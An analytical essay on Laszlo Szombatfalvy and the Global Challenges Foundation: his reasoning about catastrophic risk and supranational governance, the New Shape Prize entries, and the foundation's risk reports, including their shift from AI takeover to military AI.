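# Laszlo Szombatfalvy and the Global Challenges Foundation on global catastrophic risk

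## Szombatfalvy's argument for global decision-making

Laszlo Szombatfalvy (1927–2022) was a Hungarian-born Swedish investor who gave about half of his fortune to found the Global Challenges Foundation, a non-profit organisation in Stockholm. The foundation works on global catastrophic risk, meaning a possible event or process that threatens the lives of a large part of humanity across several continents. *A Swedish Billionaire Invites Ideas for a New UN* (Nastranis, 2017) reports that the foundation sets the threshold at a threat to the survival of at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. A nuclear war between large powers or a pandemic far worse than any on record would count, but an earthquake that flattens one city would not.

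Szombatfalvy's other subject was global governance, meaning the rules, institutions and procedures that states and others use to make decisions on problems that cross borders. It includes the United Nations and climate treaties, but does not necessarily mean a world government. His experience with the stock market led him to think that current global governance cannot cope with global catastrophic risk.

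Szombatfalvy grew up in Budapest and began to study law after the Second World War, but switched to art, then the least politically sensitive branch of education, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Laszlo Szombatfalvy, founder and history*. He became a professional illusionist. In 1956, the year of the Hungarian uprising against Soviet rule, he fled to Sweden with nothing and for a while performed magic in the refugee camps. He went to business school, worked in the finance department of Swedish Shell, and in the mid-1960s began buying shares with 6,000 kronor. From 1971 he traded full-time. He chose shares without a formula. He studied a company, its industry and its managers, made an optimistic and a pessimistic long-term forecast of its dividends, and bought where the price looked low and the risk small. Over 45 years he earned an average of 30 per cent a year, according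 to a profile in the business magazine Veckans Affärer, reposted by TRANSCEND.

Szombatfalvy withdrew from the market in the late 1980s, at about sixty, and turned to world problems, which had already interested him for years. In the foreword to Szombatfalvy's *The Greatest Challenges of Our Time* (2009), Anders Wijkman, a former head of the Red Cross in Sweden, recalls that Szombatfalvy telephoned him during the Brezhnev and Reagan years. Szombatfalvy wanted to pay for a feature film against nuclear weapons and in favour of a new world order, whatever it cost, and hoped that Wijkman could get Ingmar Bergman to direct it. Wijkman tried to recruit Bergman but failed.

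### The book of 2009

Szombatfalvy admits early in his short book that he is not a scientist. He names four "mega-problems": environmental damage, climate change, political violence and poverty. Environmental damage, which he treats separately from climate change, includes deforestation and the exhaustion of fresh water, and could in the worst case leave the planet more or less uninhabitable. The greatest danger of political violence lies in weapons of mass destruction. Poverty does not threaten mankind as a whole, but he reckons that it already kills more people than the other three together. The book does not mention artificial intelligence.

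Szombatfalvy traces all of these problems to three causes that politicians seldom discuss: population growth, states that are "far too sovereign", and a public that does not understand the dangers. On population, he wants people everywhere to accept that a woman has no human right to more than two children.

Szombatfalvy's treatment of risk comes from his former profession. He gives a risk two components, the damage a disaster could do and the probability that it happens, and for ordinary losses he multiplies them. The theoretical insurance premium for a house is the cost of rebuilding it multiplied by the yearly chance of a total fire. The same calculation works for lives. In an example that is not his own, a 1 per cent chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of ten million deaths. "Expected" here means the average over many runs of the same gamble, but humanity would run it only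 once and would lose either nobody or a billion people.

Szombatfalvy did not think multiplying probability by damage was enough where money cannot replace the loss. He imagines two parents of modest means whose small daughter has a rare, often fatal illness. They borrow to pay for an expensive treatment abroad that would cure her, though the debt means five lean years. He says hardly anyone would refuse the loan even if the chance of her death were a sixth as large, or a thirtieth. In his words, "extremely large potential damage would make probability insignificant", unless the probability is so small that people act as if it were zero. To estimate that threshold, he looks at air travel, where passengers tolerate about one crash per million flights. Nobody would fly if the rate were one per thousand, and he thinks it unlikely that authorities and passengers would ever have accepted more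 than ten times the present rate.

The example is persuasive, but the rule Szombatfalvy draws from it is much too strong. He writes that once the chance of an irreparable loss is more than negligible, any sacrifice smaller than the damage itself is reasonable. If we multiply probability by deaths, removing the 1 per cent chance of a billion deaths in his illustration is worth as much as saving ten million lives for certain. Under his rule it is worth nearly as much as saving a billion, and it would be worth the same if the chance were 0.1 per cent. Parents with one sick child can perhaps reason like that, but a government that faces several such dangers cannot, because each would justify spending almost everything and the rule offers no way to rank them. He seems partly aware of this, since he also warns readers not to conclude that the size of a probability no longer matters.

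He applies this reasoning mainly to the climate. He calculates averages from the bar charts in a survey of 43 climate experts, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. On average, the experts put the chance that Greenland's ice melts almost entirely at 20 per cent if warming by the year 2200 stays below 2.7°C, 43 per cent if it is between 2.7 and 4.7°C, and 67 per cent if it is higher. For a near-collapse of the Gulf Stream, the figures are 6, 17 and 34 per cent. He then roughly estimates the chance of runaway warming, in which thawing permafrost releases methane, which warms the air and thaws more permafrost. He assumes a bell-shaped curve for the temperature at which this would start and combines it with three published forecasts of warming. The results differ a good deal, but none is negligible, which he considers decisive.

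Szombatfalvy asks politicians to commission scientists to report the worst damage that climate change could do, together with its probability. He wants them to stop treating 2°C as a safe limit, because nobody knows which temperature would trigger a catastrophe, which concentration of greenhouse gas would produce that temperature, or which emissions would produce that concentration, and a fixed limit gives the public false reassurance. In his view, the goal should be to make the risk as small as reasonable sacrifices allow, after an open debate about how large those sacrifices should be and how countries should share them. Taxes and fees, equal for competitors in all countries, should put a price on the use of nature. Alongside the ordinary negotiations, leaders should begin the long work of reducing the sovereignty of their own states. Nastranis reprints his advice to young people to vote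 out incompetent politicians because "you cannot afford them".

### The preface of 2015

To promote these ideas, Szombatfalvy donated SEK 500 million in 2012 to create the Global Challenges Foundation, and he chaired its board until his death. The foundation gives 2012 as its founding year, though other accounts say it started in March 2013. Its stated aim is to increase knowledge of the most pressing global risks and to stimulate discussion of "new, better, and more equitable models" for managing them. The second part of that aim comes directly from the book.

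The most compact statement of his case is the two-page preface that he signed for the Global Challenges Foundation's *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (2015), a report that widened the field from his four problems to twelve, AI included. In order, the argument runs:

1. Risk is the damage an extreme disaster could cause, multiplied by the probability that it happens.
2. For the worst disasters the probability is usually small, but the damage is so great that people must take the risk seriously.
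3. Certain global catastrophes are considerably more probable than anything people would accept in everyday life, where far less is at stake.
4. Neither the public nor decision-makers know this, because scientific reports and the media concentrate on the most likely outcome.
5. Countermeasures against global risks require global responses, and therefore global decisions.
6. No body exists that can take such decisions, and no functioning global legal system.
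7. So the risks grow.

He ends with three questions for debate: what probability of extreme disaster is acceptable, which countermeasures are best, and how the world can create an effective system of global decision-making, "with or without a global legal system". He notes that the first question has never reached the political agenda.

Step 1 improves on the book because it drops the exception for irreplaceable losses, and with it the rule that any non-negligible chance of such a loss justifies almost any sacrifice. Plain multiplication at least allows a comparison between dangers.

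Step 3 is weaker than it looks. In the book, Szombatfalvy calculates that even on an optimistic view, a climate catastrophe is a thousand times more probable than an accident on a car journey. But the car figure is the risk of one trip, while the climate figure is the risk over a very long period. A regular driver makes a thousand trips within a few years, and so accepts a similar probability of an accident, spread over many small occasions. People do not accept that probability anywhere else when the potential damage is on the scale of a climate catastrophe. The argument depends on probability multiplied by damage, which step 1 supplies. The claim about probability alone adds alarm but little support.

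The probabilities may also be unreliable. The chapter *UN Specialized Agencies and Governance for Global Risks* points out that risk assessment is always difficult, and more so for distant or infrequent disasters. The climate survey relies on 14 to 22 people for each event, all of whom considered themselves qualified to judge it. Szombatfalvy replies that readers should ignore the apparent precision and ask only whether the probability is negligible. If the experts put it at one in a hundred, and a sceptic gives them only a 1 per cent chance of being right, that still leaves a probability of one in ten thousand, a risk nobody would accept when boarding an aircraft.

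For climate change that reply seems good enough, because the science rests on a great deal of measurement and trusting it only 1 per cent would be absurd. But where a danger has no precedent and the estimate depends on a chain of conjectures, even 1 per cent may be too much trust, and the result then depends on the discount someone chose. A 10 per cent chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of a hundred million lives, while a 0.01 per cent chance is an expected loss of a hundred thousand. If informed people can disagree by that much, the calculation shows that the danger deserves study, but not how much the world should pay to avoid it or whether it should come before another.

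Step 4 has decent evidence behind it. The Global Challenges Foundation observes that most reports on climate impacts leave warming beyond five or six degrees out of their tables and graphs. Szombatfalvy's book gives a good example, comparing three forecasts for the same concentration of greenhouse gas, 450 parts per million. One, from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject, gave a range of 1.4 to 3.1°C, with 2.1 as the most likely value. Another, a synthesis of eleven studies, gave 0.8 to 6.4°C. The ranges differ partly because the panel's covers a smaller share of the possible outcomes, and someone who reads only that range won't learn that warming could reach six degrees. Still, Szombatfalvy overstates the point when he writes that nobody has investigated the probabilities of the great catastrophes, or at least not published on them. A chapter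 later he quotes published estimates, which politicians and newspapers had paid little attention to.

### Whether a shared danger needs a new authority

Steps 5 and 6 contain the political conclusion. Szombatfalvy argues in the book that global problems need global action, that global action needs global decisions, and that only a supranational body, one whose decisions bind states, can take global decisions. The last claim is the doubtful one, because states regularly take joint decisions by treaty. Szombatfalvy knows this, but objects that negotiations drag on while the problem grows, that national interests weaken the result, and that states that break their promises face no sanctions.

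The best counterexample is in Szombatfalvy's own book. Industrial chlorine compounds were destroying the ozone layer, and after researchers found the cause, most countries agreed to ban their release in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. They did this without a world authority, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Szombatfalvy explains the success by saying that the danger was imminent and the remedy cheap. He is probably right, but then the need for a new authority depends on how much it costs to act and how much a state gains by leaving the effort to others, and does not follow from the danger being global. Some global dangers may not need joint action at all, since one capable space agency could in principle deflect an asteroid.

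A coalition is another possibility, and it looks rather practical from the figures in an appendix to the book. Eleven countries and the European Union held 68 per cent of the world's population in 2009, and in 2007 they emitted about 21.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, well over half the world total. These twelve parties could do most of what is needed on emissions if they agreed. The foundation has also worked through treaties. Before the 2015 Paris climate conference, it financed a petition by leading climate scientists on what governments should commit to there, as Nastranis records.

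His case is strongest on nuclear weapons. He argues that as long as one nuclear power distrusts the intentions of the United States, it will keep its bombs, since only they can offset American conventional strength. A better treaty would not remove that distrust, so he concludes that only general disarmament under a global legal order would end the danger. But the same distrust stands in the way of that legal order. He lists hostility and suspicion among the obstacles and says that none is impossible to overcome, but he does not explain how states that refuse to give up warheads under a treaty would come to give up whole armies to a world police force.

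Szombatfalvy proposes a neutral assembly for global questions, with rules so "watertight" that no state or group of states could turn it to its own advantage. International courts would settle conflicts between nations, and a supranational force would replace national ones. He does not want a world federation modeled on the United States, because languages, economies and political systems differ too much. Members would not have to be democracies, because that condition, he says, would prevent talks with China from even starting.

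Szombatfalvy answers the objection that such a body would bring bureaucracy and corruption by pointing out that every state has both, and that nobody proposes to abolish courts and hospitals because of them. This is fair, though people can sometimes leave a badly run country, which would not be possible if the whole world were badly run. He is more careful about abuse of power. If no design proves entirely safe, he would take the safest available and compare its risks with those of keeping fully sovereign states. He would adopt the new system only if its risks were obviously smaller.

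That is a reasonable test, and he was consistent in applying his method to his own proposal. But nobody can put a probability on a world authority turning into a tyranny, and the damage might be as lasting as that of the disasters it was meant to prevent. The report he prefaced in 2015 lists bad global governance among its twelve risks. A failed treaty or coalition does less harm, which is a reason to try those first wherever they might work. The phrase "with or without" in Szombatfalvy's third question allows for this approach, but the book mostly does not. He also conceded that no detailed proposal for a secure supranational body seemed to exist, and in 2016 his foundation offered prize money for new models.

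## The New Shape Prize and the governance work that followed

The Global Challenges Foundation opened "The Global Challenges Prize 2017: A New Shape", later known as the New Shape Prize, on 24 November 2016. It advertised US$5 million for new models of global decision-making, and anyone in the world could enter, alone or in a group. The foundation's launch statement, *Re-Shape Global Cooperation to Tackle Risks to Humanity, Foundation Urges* (2016), repeats the founder's view that the worst risks have outgrown the institutions built after the Second World War.

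### Rules and judging

Entrants had to design institutions able to make decisions about the problems listed in the rules, not solve those problems themselves. The list covered climate change, other environmental damage, violent conflict, extreme poverty and population growth. It did not include AI, one of the twelve risks in the foundation's 2015 report.

The original rules, reprinted in AlphaGamma's *The Global Challenges Prize 2017*, set seven criteria. Decisions had to serve all humankind and respect the equal value of all people. They had to be made without crippling delays, and the model needed the means to carry them out. It also needed fair financing, a guarantee of international security, the ability to revise itself, and decision-makers whom others could hold to account. The last criterion included protection against abuse of power, through a mechanism that could annul decisions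 beyond the model's mandate and step in when officials failed to do their job. The model also had to be feasible within the foreseeable future, and therefore acceptable to the major states, which was probably harder than meeting any of the seven criteria.

The criteria changed during the competition. Two of the three winning entries argue their case under eight headings, where abuse of power is listed separately and general security no longer appears. The change mattered because neither entry could have met the original requirement to guarantee nations protection from external attack.

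The foundation also moved the deadline for entries from 24 May to September 2017, and the awards from November 2017 to May 2018. Over 10,500 individuals and teams registered, according to an email from the organisers in OccupySF's *New Shape Prize 2017*, and 2,702 entries arrived from 122 countries. The International Environment Forum's *New Shape Forum, Stockholm* describes how regional panels reviewed all the entries, a global panel picked about a hundred semi-finalists, and 14 finalists presented their proposals to a jury of eight in Stockholm. The finalists included an attorney with a blockchain scheme, a science fiction author with a league of sustainable cities, and a Princeton student with a model based on clubs of states. Maria Ivanova, a professor of global governance, chaired the jury, which included a philosopher, a former head of an oceanographic institution and a former president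 of Kiribati. No member represented a major power, so the jury had to guess what the major powers would accept.

The foundation had promised in the rules to pay out the whole US$5 million, but it awarded three proposals US$600,000 each, or US$1.8 million in total. Democracy Without Borders, whose director had entered a plan for a world legislature, noted the difference, but the foundation seems never to have explained it in public. Perhaps the jury found no complete model. The foundation announced at the same time that it would support work on "more holistic models", which suggests that it did not think it had one yet. That would be a respectable reason to hold money back, but the rules included no such exception.

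### A stronger United Nations

*Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century* comes closest to what Szombatfalvy had in mind. Augusto Lopez-Claros of Georgetown University and the World Bank wrote it with Arthur Dahl, a retired UN environment official, and Maja Groff, an international lawyer. In the text, reprinted by Countercurrents (2018), they propose revising the UN Charter so that the General Assembly could pass binding laws on peace, security and the global environment.

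The Assembly would have 758 seats, allocated by population, from 40 for each of the three largest countries to one for each of the 40 smallest. Seat numbers would vary much less than population. The United States, with about a quarter of India's population, would have as many seats as India. National parliaments would choose the members at first, and after sixteen years voters would elect all of them. A second, advisory chamber would be drawn from civil society.

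An Executive Council of 24 members would replace the Security Council, and no single state would have a veto. Important decisions would need 16 votes, including a majority of the eight most populous members and a majority of the other sixteen. Any four of the eight most populous members could therefore still block such a decision.

The International Court of Justice would gain jurisdiction over all members, whether or not they consented to a case. The UN could enforce the court's judgments through sanctions and, as a last resort, through a standing force of 500,000 to a million volunteers. No country could supply more than 3 per cent of the force, and none of the eight most populous countries could host a base. A force of 800,000 might cost US$70 billion a year, slightly less than 0.1 per cent of world output. After two years of preparation, states would spend ten years reducing their own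 armies to what they need for self-defence, narrowly defined, and nuclear weapons would be illegal. A special chamber of the court would apply a bill of rights limiting what the UN could do to individuals.

This is the only winning entry that fully answers who decides, on what, and with what force behind the decision. The difficulty is putting its system in place. The first step is a general conference to review the Charter under its Article 109. If the five permanent members of the Security Council block the conference or its results, the Assembly would try to abolish the rule that every amendment needs their agreement, but abolishing it is itself an amendment that needs their agreement. The proposal suggests that a large majority of states might change the rule informally, through practice, or found a new organisation without the permanent members, much as states created the International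 Criminal Court. Unlike a court, which can do useful work for the states that join it, a disarmament scheme can do little if the states with the largest arsenals stay outside.

Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff reply that a severe crisis can make people accept what seemed impossible a few years earlier, as the Second World War did with the UN. The historical point is fair, but the competition was meant to prevent such a crisis.

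### A smaller United Nations

Natalie Samarasinghe (2018), then executive director of the United Nations Association in Britain, took nearly the opposite approach in *A Truly Global Partnership*. She regarded Security Council reform as a "red herring", since the permanent members would have to approve it and are in no rush to do so. Her proposal instead concerns the UN's agencies, funds and programmes, which can change their own membership rules without amending the Charter.

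States would keep half the seats on the governing bodies of these agencies, while companies, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and youth organisations would share the other half. The board of the World Food Programme, for example, would grow from 36 states to 72 members. After experts had publicly vetted the candidates, states would elect the non-state members of an agency's general conference by a two-thirds majority. These members would serve five-year terms, renewable once. Her precedent is the International Labour Organization, where governments have shared decisions with employers and workers since 1919.

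Her second reform would transfer most of the UN's development work to companies and NGOs that bid for contracts. By her figures, this work takes about 75 per cent of the UN's funding and two thirds of its staff. The UN could then concentrate on conflicts, human rights and complex emergencies, which others cannot easily take over. The reform would give nobody new power to compel a state. Contracts, public assessments and the risk of losing a seat would keep the companies and NGOs in check.

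One agency could try this alone, and others could follow if it worked. But the proposal offers little against the dangers that worried Szombatfalvy most. Samarasinghe expects better crisis prevention to make the Security Council less important over time, but the proposal does little to ensure this. It also creates a conflict of interest, because organisations on an agency's board would help decide which tasks it gives up and could then bid for them. To guard against this, she proposes vetting, published assessments and consultation with the people affected.

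Samarasinghe miscalculates the financing. She says an annual fee of 0.01 per cent of the market value of certain large companies would raise US$64.5 billion, more than the UN system costs. Her own inputs give about US$0.65 billion, and the fee would have to be 1 per cent to reach her figure. She makes the same mistake with membership dues, where ten companies with revenues of US$5 billion each would pay US$5 million in total, not US$500 million. She offers these sums only as illustrations, but they are her main support for saying that money is not in short supply.

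### Mass deliberation with AI

Soushiant Zanganehpour (2018), in *AI-Supported Global Governance through Bottom-Up Deliberation*, regards nation states as the obstacle and wants citizens to make policy more directly. He had founded Swae, a company whose software collects and develops ideas from employees and citizens, and one of the tools he proposes resembles that software.

The process begins with a digital identity on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter. A citizen writes a proposal anonymously, and an AI tool helps with facts, language and structure. Other people then debate it. A second tool, modelled on the platform Pol.is, searches large numbers of opinions for points on which opposed groups agree. Simulators estimate what competing proposals would cost and what side effects they might have. A "ministry of ideas" collects the most popular proposals and passes them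 to city, national and global citizens' parliaments. On each issue, people there vote themselves or lend their vote to somebody they trust, a system called liquid democracy. A public tracker then compares what officials promised with what they did.

AI has considerable influence over what people vote on in this system, though it does not vote itself. If a simulator wrongly shows a plan to be ruinous, or the deliberation tool omits a minority's concern, that plan or concern may never reach a parliament. AI would also screen out proposals hostile to particular groups, partly by keywords. Zanganehpour's section on abuse of power deals with concentrated authority, irrational crowds and hackers, and leaves design faults to a pilot phase. A blockchain protects an identity after registration, but somebody still has to check that each person is real and has registered only once.

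The writing aid is now ordinary technology, but the institutional problems remain. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) still lists the difficulty of protecting minority voices, the shortage of trained staff and dependence on commercial vendors among the obstacles to AI-supported deliberation.

Zanganehpour's best evidence comes from citizens' assemblies on electoral reform in Canada and the Netherlands. Members who lost the vote accepted the result because they trusted the process, and their trust in one another grew. Members also became more politically engaged, but a comparison group that did not take part did not. If acceptance depends on taking part, the billions of people who never log in to a global parliament would be much less likely to accept its decisions than its users would.

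Enforcement is the weakest part. At first the new institutions would only publish alternatives to government policy, lobby for them and run trials in special zones. Later they would attract enough users, authority and eventually tax money to compete with states. A court staffed by experts from the crowd could bind only people who had opted in, and a government that ignores a treaty could ignore these institutions more easily.

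### Objections to the prize

Prizes suit problems where everyone can see whether a solution works, such as getting a spacecraft into space. Nobody can test a world legislature before the world adopts it. The Council on Foreign Relations names the New Shape Prize as an essay contest whose judging is necessarily subjective, so awards can easily go to the wrong entries. In *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) found little empirical evidence on the question and concluded that prizes work when the goal is clear and the path to it unknown. The New Shape Prize's goal was not very clear. The jury gave equal awards to proposals for a UN with an army, a UN with fewer tasks and a system that bypasses governments, whereas a jury with a firm standard would probably have ranked them.

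The essay site Laetus in Praesens objects that everyone who thinks about such matters has a plan to fix the world and feels unheard, and that entrants may write what the selectors will find credible. Samarasinghe's winning entry contains a more awkward criticism. She writes of the Security Council that "it is not for lack of ideas that progress remains elusive", and blames a lack of political will and privileges that their holders fiercely guard. The entry by Lopez-Claros and his colleagues unintentionally supports her, since it builds on a detailed plan for Charter revision that Clark and Sohn worked out in the 1950s and 1960s and that the major powers did not want.

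The feasibility condition was the organisers' answer to this problem. One World Trust's *The right question to save the world* praises it for ruling out plans that first require every state to become a democracy, and for saying "foreseeable future" instead of setting an arbitrary date. The wording was sensible, but the jury did not apply it strictly, since one winning entry includes a plan in case the permanent members refuse. At the ceremony Ivanova defended the prize on different grounds, saying it had "unleashed the creativity of thousands" and launched a community of thinkers and advocates. This is probably true, but the foundation had advertised for a model that major states would accept.

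### What became of the proposals

The foundation had promised at the launch to promote the winning ideas. After the forum, it selected five working groups based on how operational, legitimate and viable their ideas were, according to Common Home of Humanity's *Global Challenges Foundation*. Common Home of Humanity was one of the five, although its proposal for a legal framework for the planet as shared property had been a losing finalist. It also took part in the Paris Peace Forum.

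Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff expanded their entry into a 400-page book for Cambridge University Press, due in January 2020, and met the foundation in October 2019 to discuss further steps, according to the International Environment Forum's *Global Governance and the Emergence of Global Institutions for the 21st Century*. Lopez-Claros went on to lead the Global Governance Forum, which works on UN reform. The foundation now supports the forum and the Article 109 coalition, which seeks the UN Charter review that the winning entry described. Under Article 109, two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call a review conference. The permanent members cannot veto the conference, but they can refuse to ratify its decisions.

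So far states have adopted none of the central reforms. The Security Council veto remains in place, the UN has no standing force, and the world court's jurisdiction still depends on states' consent.

Samarasinghe said in her *Remarks to the Coalition for the UN We Need Global Town Hall* (2021) that she helped run the UN's global public consultation for its 75th anniversary in 2020 and co-founded Together First, a movement of NGOs for a more inclusive and accountable global system. Five years after her award, she was still urging the UN to make shared governance with non-state groups the norm, in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Five ways UN can help solve the global trust crisis* (2023). Zanganehpour's proposed global citizens' parliament does not exist, though several of its components, such as Pol.is and Swae, were in use before he won.

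### The foundation's approach in 2026

According to the Global Challenges Foundation's *About*, the foundation still wants better models of global decision-making but now pursues them through partners and existing reform processes. In the conclusion of its *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), three foundation managers, Eva Mineur, Anna Möller-Loswick and Anja Olin-Pape, write that they expect some institutions to adapt from within while new ones grow beside them. They want to connect research, civil society and policymakers so that promising ideas reach governments.

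The first leads from fragmentation to connection and adaptability. Separate agencies handle forests and oceans, although damage to one affects the other, and funders often divide their work the same way. The foundation's partners here include the Igarapé Institute, which is exploring a Global Climate and Nature Council, and a United Nations University centre that advocates a UN commissioner for future generations. Democracy Without Borders and the ISWE Foundation develop ways for citizens to take part in global decisions, which is the closest equivalent to Zanganehpour's idea.

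The shift towards legitimacy means that states should follow the rules they have made, apply them consistently, and fill the gaps. Article 36 wants a new legal instrument on autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The organisation is unrelated to the Charter coalition, despite the similar name. Stop Ecocide International wants the mass destruction of nature to become the fifth crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court. The European Centre for Constitutional and Human Rights works on gaps in the law against wars of aggression.

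The third shift, inclusion, concerns the Global South's weak position in bodies such as the Security Council and in climate finance. It covers the work on Charter reform and three organisations that arrange dialogue between vulnerable and more powerful states.

This is a vague programme. Few people would argue for fragmentation, illegitimacy or exclusion, and the conclusion does not rank the three shifts or give a measure of success for any of them. The individual campaigns are much better defined. After some years, a funder can check whether states have added ecocide to the statute and decide whether to continue. In that respect the new approach improves on the prize, whose jury had to choose among proposals before any of them had results.

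The new approach is also less ambitious than Szombatfalvy's. He wanted a supranational body, whereas the managers want stronger law and more effective multilateral institutions, and welcome "coalitions of the willing". They share his concern with improbable disasters, and cite him when they compare asteroids with a collapse of the Atlantic ocean circulation. A coordinated international response to an asteroid begins once the probability of impact exceeds 1 per cent. No comparable mechanism exists for the collapse of the ocean circulation, although they consider that risk far higher.

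Szombatfalvy asked what probability of catastrophe the world should tolerate, and the asteroid procedure settles this for one danger without a world authority. But no country profits from an asteroid strike, and none has to give up an army or an industry to prevent one. Reducing the dangers from weapons and emissions would require some states to give up a great deal, and the foundation's partners working on these dangers depend on the same governments whose consent the foundation could not obtain through the prize.

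## The annual risk reports since 2016 and their account of AI

In the spring of 2016, some months before it opened the New Shape Prize, the Global Challenges Foundation published the first report in its series *Global Catastrophic Risks*. According to Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025), editions followed for 2017, 2018, 2020, 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2026. The series now appears every two years. The 2026 edition came out on 15 December 2025, so the next should be for 2028.

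Outside experts write the reports. A team of five wrote the 2016 edition. For the next one, according to CSER's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2017* (2017), the foundation drew on think tanks and universities worldwide, and the astronomer Martin Rees wrote the introduction. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Challenges Annual Report* (2017) notes that the foundation does not necessarily endorse the authors' statements, and the 2026 edition repeats the note. Orback (2026), in *Forward*, the foreword to the latest edition, says the purpose is open debate. The forewords also promote the foundation's own cause. The foreword to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* (2020) presents the UN Charter plan of one of the prize's winning teams.

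So a chapter on AI does not necessarily give the foundation's official view. But the foundation chooses the risks and the authors, and the note does not cover those choices. The table compares four editions.

| Edition | Risks covered | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Nuclear war, natural and engineered pandemics, climate change, geoengineering, AI, asteroids, supervolcanoes | One risk among several in a jointly written report; the extreme case is a takeover by AI |
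| 2017 | Climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroids, volcanic eruptions, nuclear war | One of three closing articles on the state of research |
| 2018 | Nuclear war, biological and chemical warfare, climate change, ecological collapse, pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes, solar geoengineering, AI, unknown risks | A chapter called "Artificial intelligence" |
| 2026 | Climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions, asteroids | A chapter by Denise Garcia on accidental escalation, in the worst case to nuclear war |

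The list of risks in the annual reports has halved since 2018. Pandemics no longer have a chapter, although the foreword to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2022* (2022) warned that COVID-19 would not be the last pandemic.

### The 2016 edition and the car crash

In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) set out to define the risks, show how they relate to one another, and say who should do what about them. Four of the five authors worked at the Global Priorities Project and one at the Future of Humanity Institute, both in Oxford. They defined a global catastrophe as anything that would kill about a tenth of the world's population "or have a comparable impact" (quoted in ScienceAlert). The foundation's current definition uses "a large part of humanity" instead of a number. The older definition is better because a reader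 can check whether a given danger qualifies.

According to IFLScience, the authors separated dangers that could strike at any time from those that are unlikely today but may grow. In Gizmodo's summary, they ranked nuclear war and pandemics first, followed by runaway climate change, geoengineering and AI.

The press took more interest in a calculation that assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction every year. The chance of surviving a century would then be 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90.5 per cent, which leaves a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction. A full-page quotation in the report added that, on that assumption, a car crash would be less than a fifth as likely to kill a typical person as the extinction of humanity.

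The 0.1 per cent figure came from the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change for the British government. The main reason Stern accepted for giving less weight to the welfare of future people was that they might never exist. He represented this in his model with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction, which he assumed rather than estimated.

Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, traces in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016) how the assumption came to be presented as a finding. The body of the report said that Stern "suggested" the figure, which was literally true, but the full-page quotation called it an "estimate". The Atlantic then based an article on it, and other outlets followed. Fortune (2016) told its readers that they were more likely to die in a human extinction event than in a fatal car accident, and BioEdge's *Eve of Destruction?* gave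 the 9.5 per cent as the report's own conclusion. Both also wrongly placed the Stockholm foundation in the UK.

A critic on Tumblr noticed the mistake. The authors published errata that accepted the criticism and linked to it, and they got The Atlantic to correct its text. The magazine's correction introduced a new error: it gave the chance as 0.01, but 0.1 per cent is 0.001.

Sandman thinks that the report's main point still holds. People take precautions against car crashes although a crash is unlikely, so they should also take precautions against unlikely catastrophes. He is right, but how much precaution makes sense depends on the withdrawn figure. History offers a rough substitute. Sandman notes that only two events have killed a tenth of humanity, both of them pandemics. If he means the plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the Black Death in the fourteenth, the rate is two in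 about 1,500 years, or 0.13 per cent a year. Since such an event kills one person in ten, the yearly risk to any one person would be about 0.013 per cent. An American's yearly risk of dying in a car crash, by Fortune's figure of 1 in 9,395, is about 0.011 per cent. By this crude estimate the two risks are about equal, though medieval plagues are little help in estimating the risk from nuclear weapons or AI.

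Sandman also raises a problem with the foundation's whole approach. Szombatfalvy believed that people put up with catastrophic risks because nobody tells them the probabilities. Sandman expects many readers to explain away even an indisputable figure by assuming that such an enormous catastrophe must be extremely improbable. Others feel they can do nothing about the risk, or that it is not their job. In his account, fines and children's complaints did more than statistics to get people to wear seat belts.

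### From AI in general to AI in war

The foundation's 2015 report had treated AI mainly as a possible superintelligence, a system far more capable than people and beyond their control. The 2016 report still treated the risk as a takeover by AI. In the 2017 report, AI moved to one of three research articles at the end, according to PreventionWeb's *Global catastrophic risks 2017* (2017). The article is apparently the one listed in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Library* as "Recent Progress in AI and Efforts to Ensure its Safety", a title that suggests it covers AI safety in general rather than weapons.

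The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Challenges Annual Report 2018* has a chapter on AI, separate from the part on weapons of mass destruction. The contributors included Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Allan Dafoe, who studied the governance of advanced AI at Oxford. The foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* also has a chapter on AI. By 2026 the subject was "AI in military decision-making".

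The chapter titles show that the reports' coverage of AI narrowed to its military use between 2018 and 2026, but they don't show in which year, since a chapter called "Artificial intelligence" could also deal with war. In the 2026 foreword, Orback lists the military use of AI among the main risks and doesn't explain why AI's other risks are left out. The Global Challenges Foundation labels the chapter simply "Artificial Intelligence" on its website, so a visitor could easily assume that the military danger is the only one AI poses.

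### Garcia's chapter

Denise Garcia is a political scientist at Northeastern University and a member of an international commission on responsible military AI. Her chapter in the Global Challenges Foundation's 2026 report is mostly about decision support systems, software that analyses data and recommends actions to a commander, who formally takes the decision. Major military powers already use them. Supporters hope they will lead to faster reactions, more accurate targeting and fewer casualties.

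Garcia mainly fears unintended escalation. When one side speeds up its decisions with AI, its adversary has to do the same or fall behind, and both then have less time to check the software's recommendations. Commanders under pressure will tend to accept these recommendations, which may be wrong because a machine-learning system can behave unpredictably in situations that its training examples did not include. War produces many such situations, and an enemy can create more by feeding the system false data. Good test results are therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform in battle.

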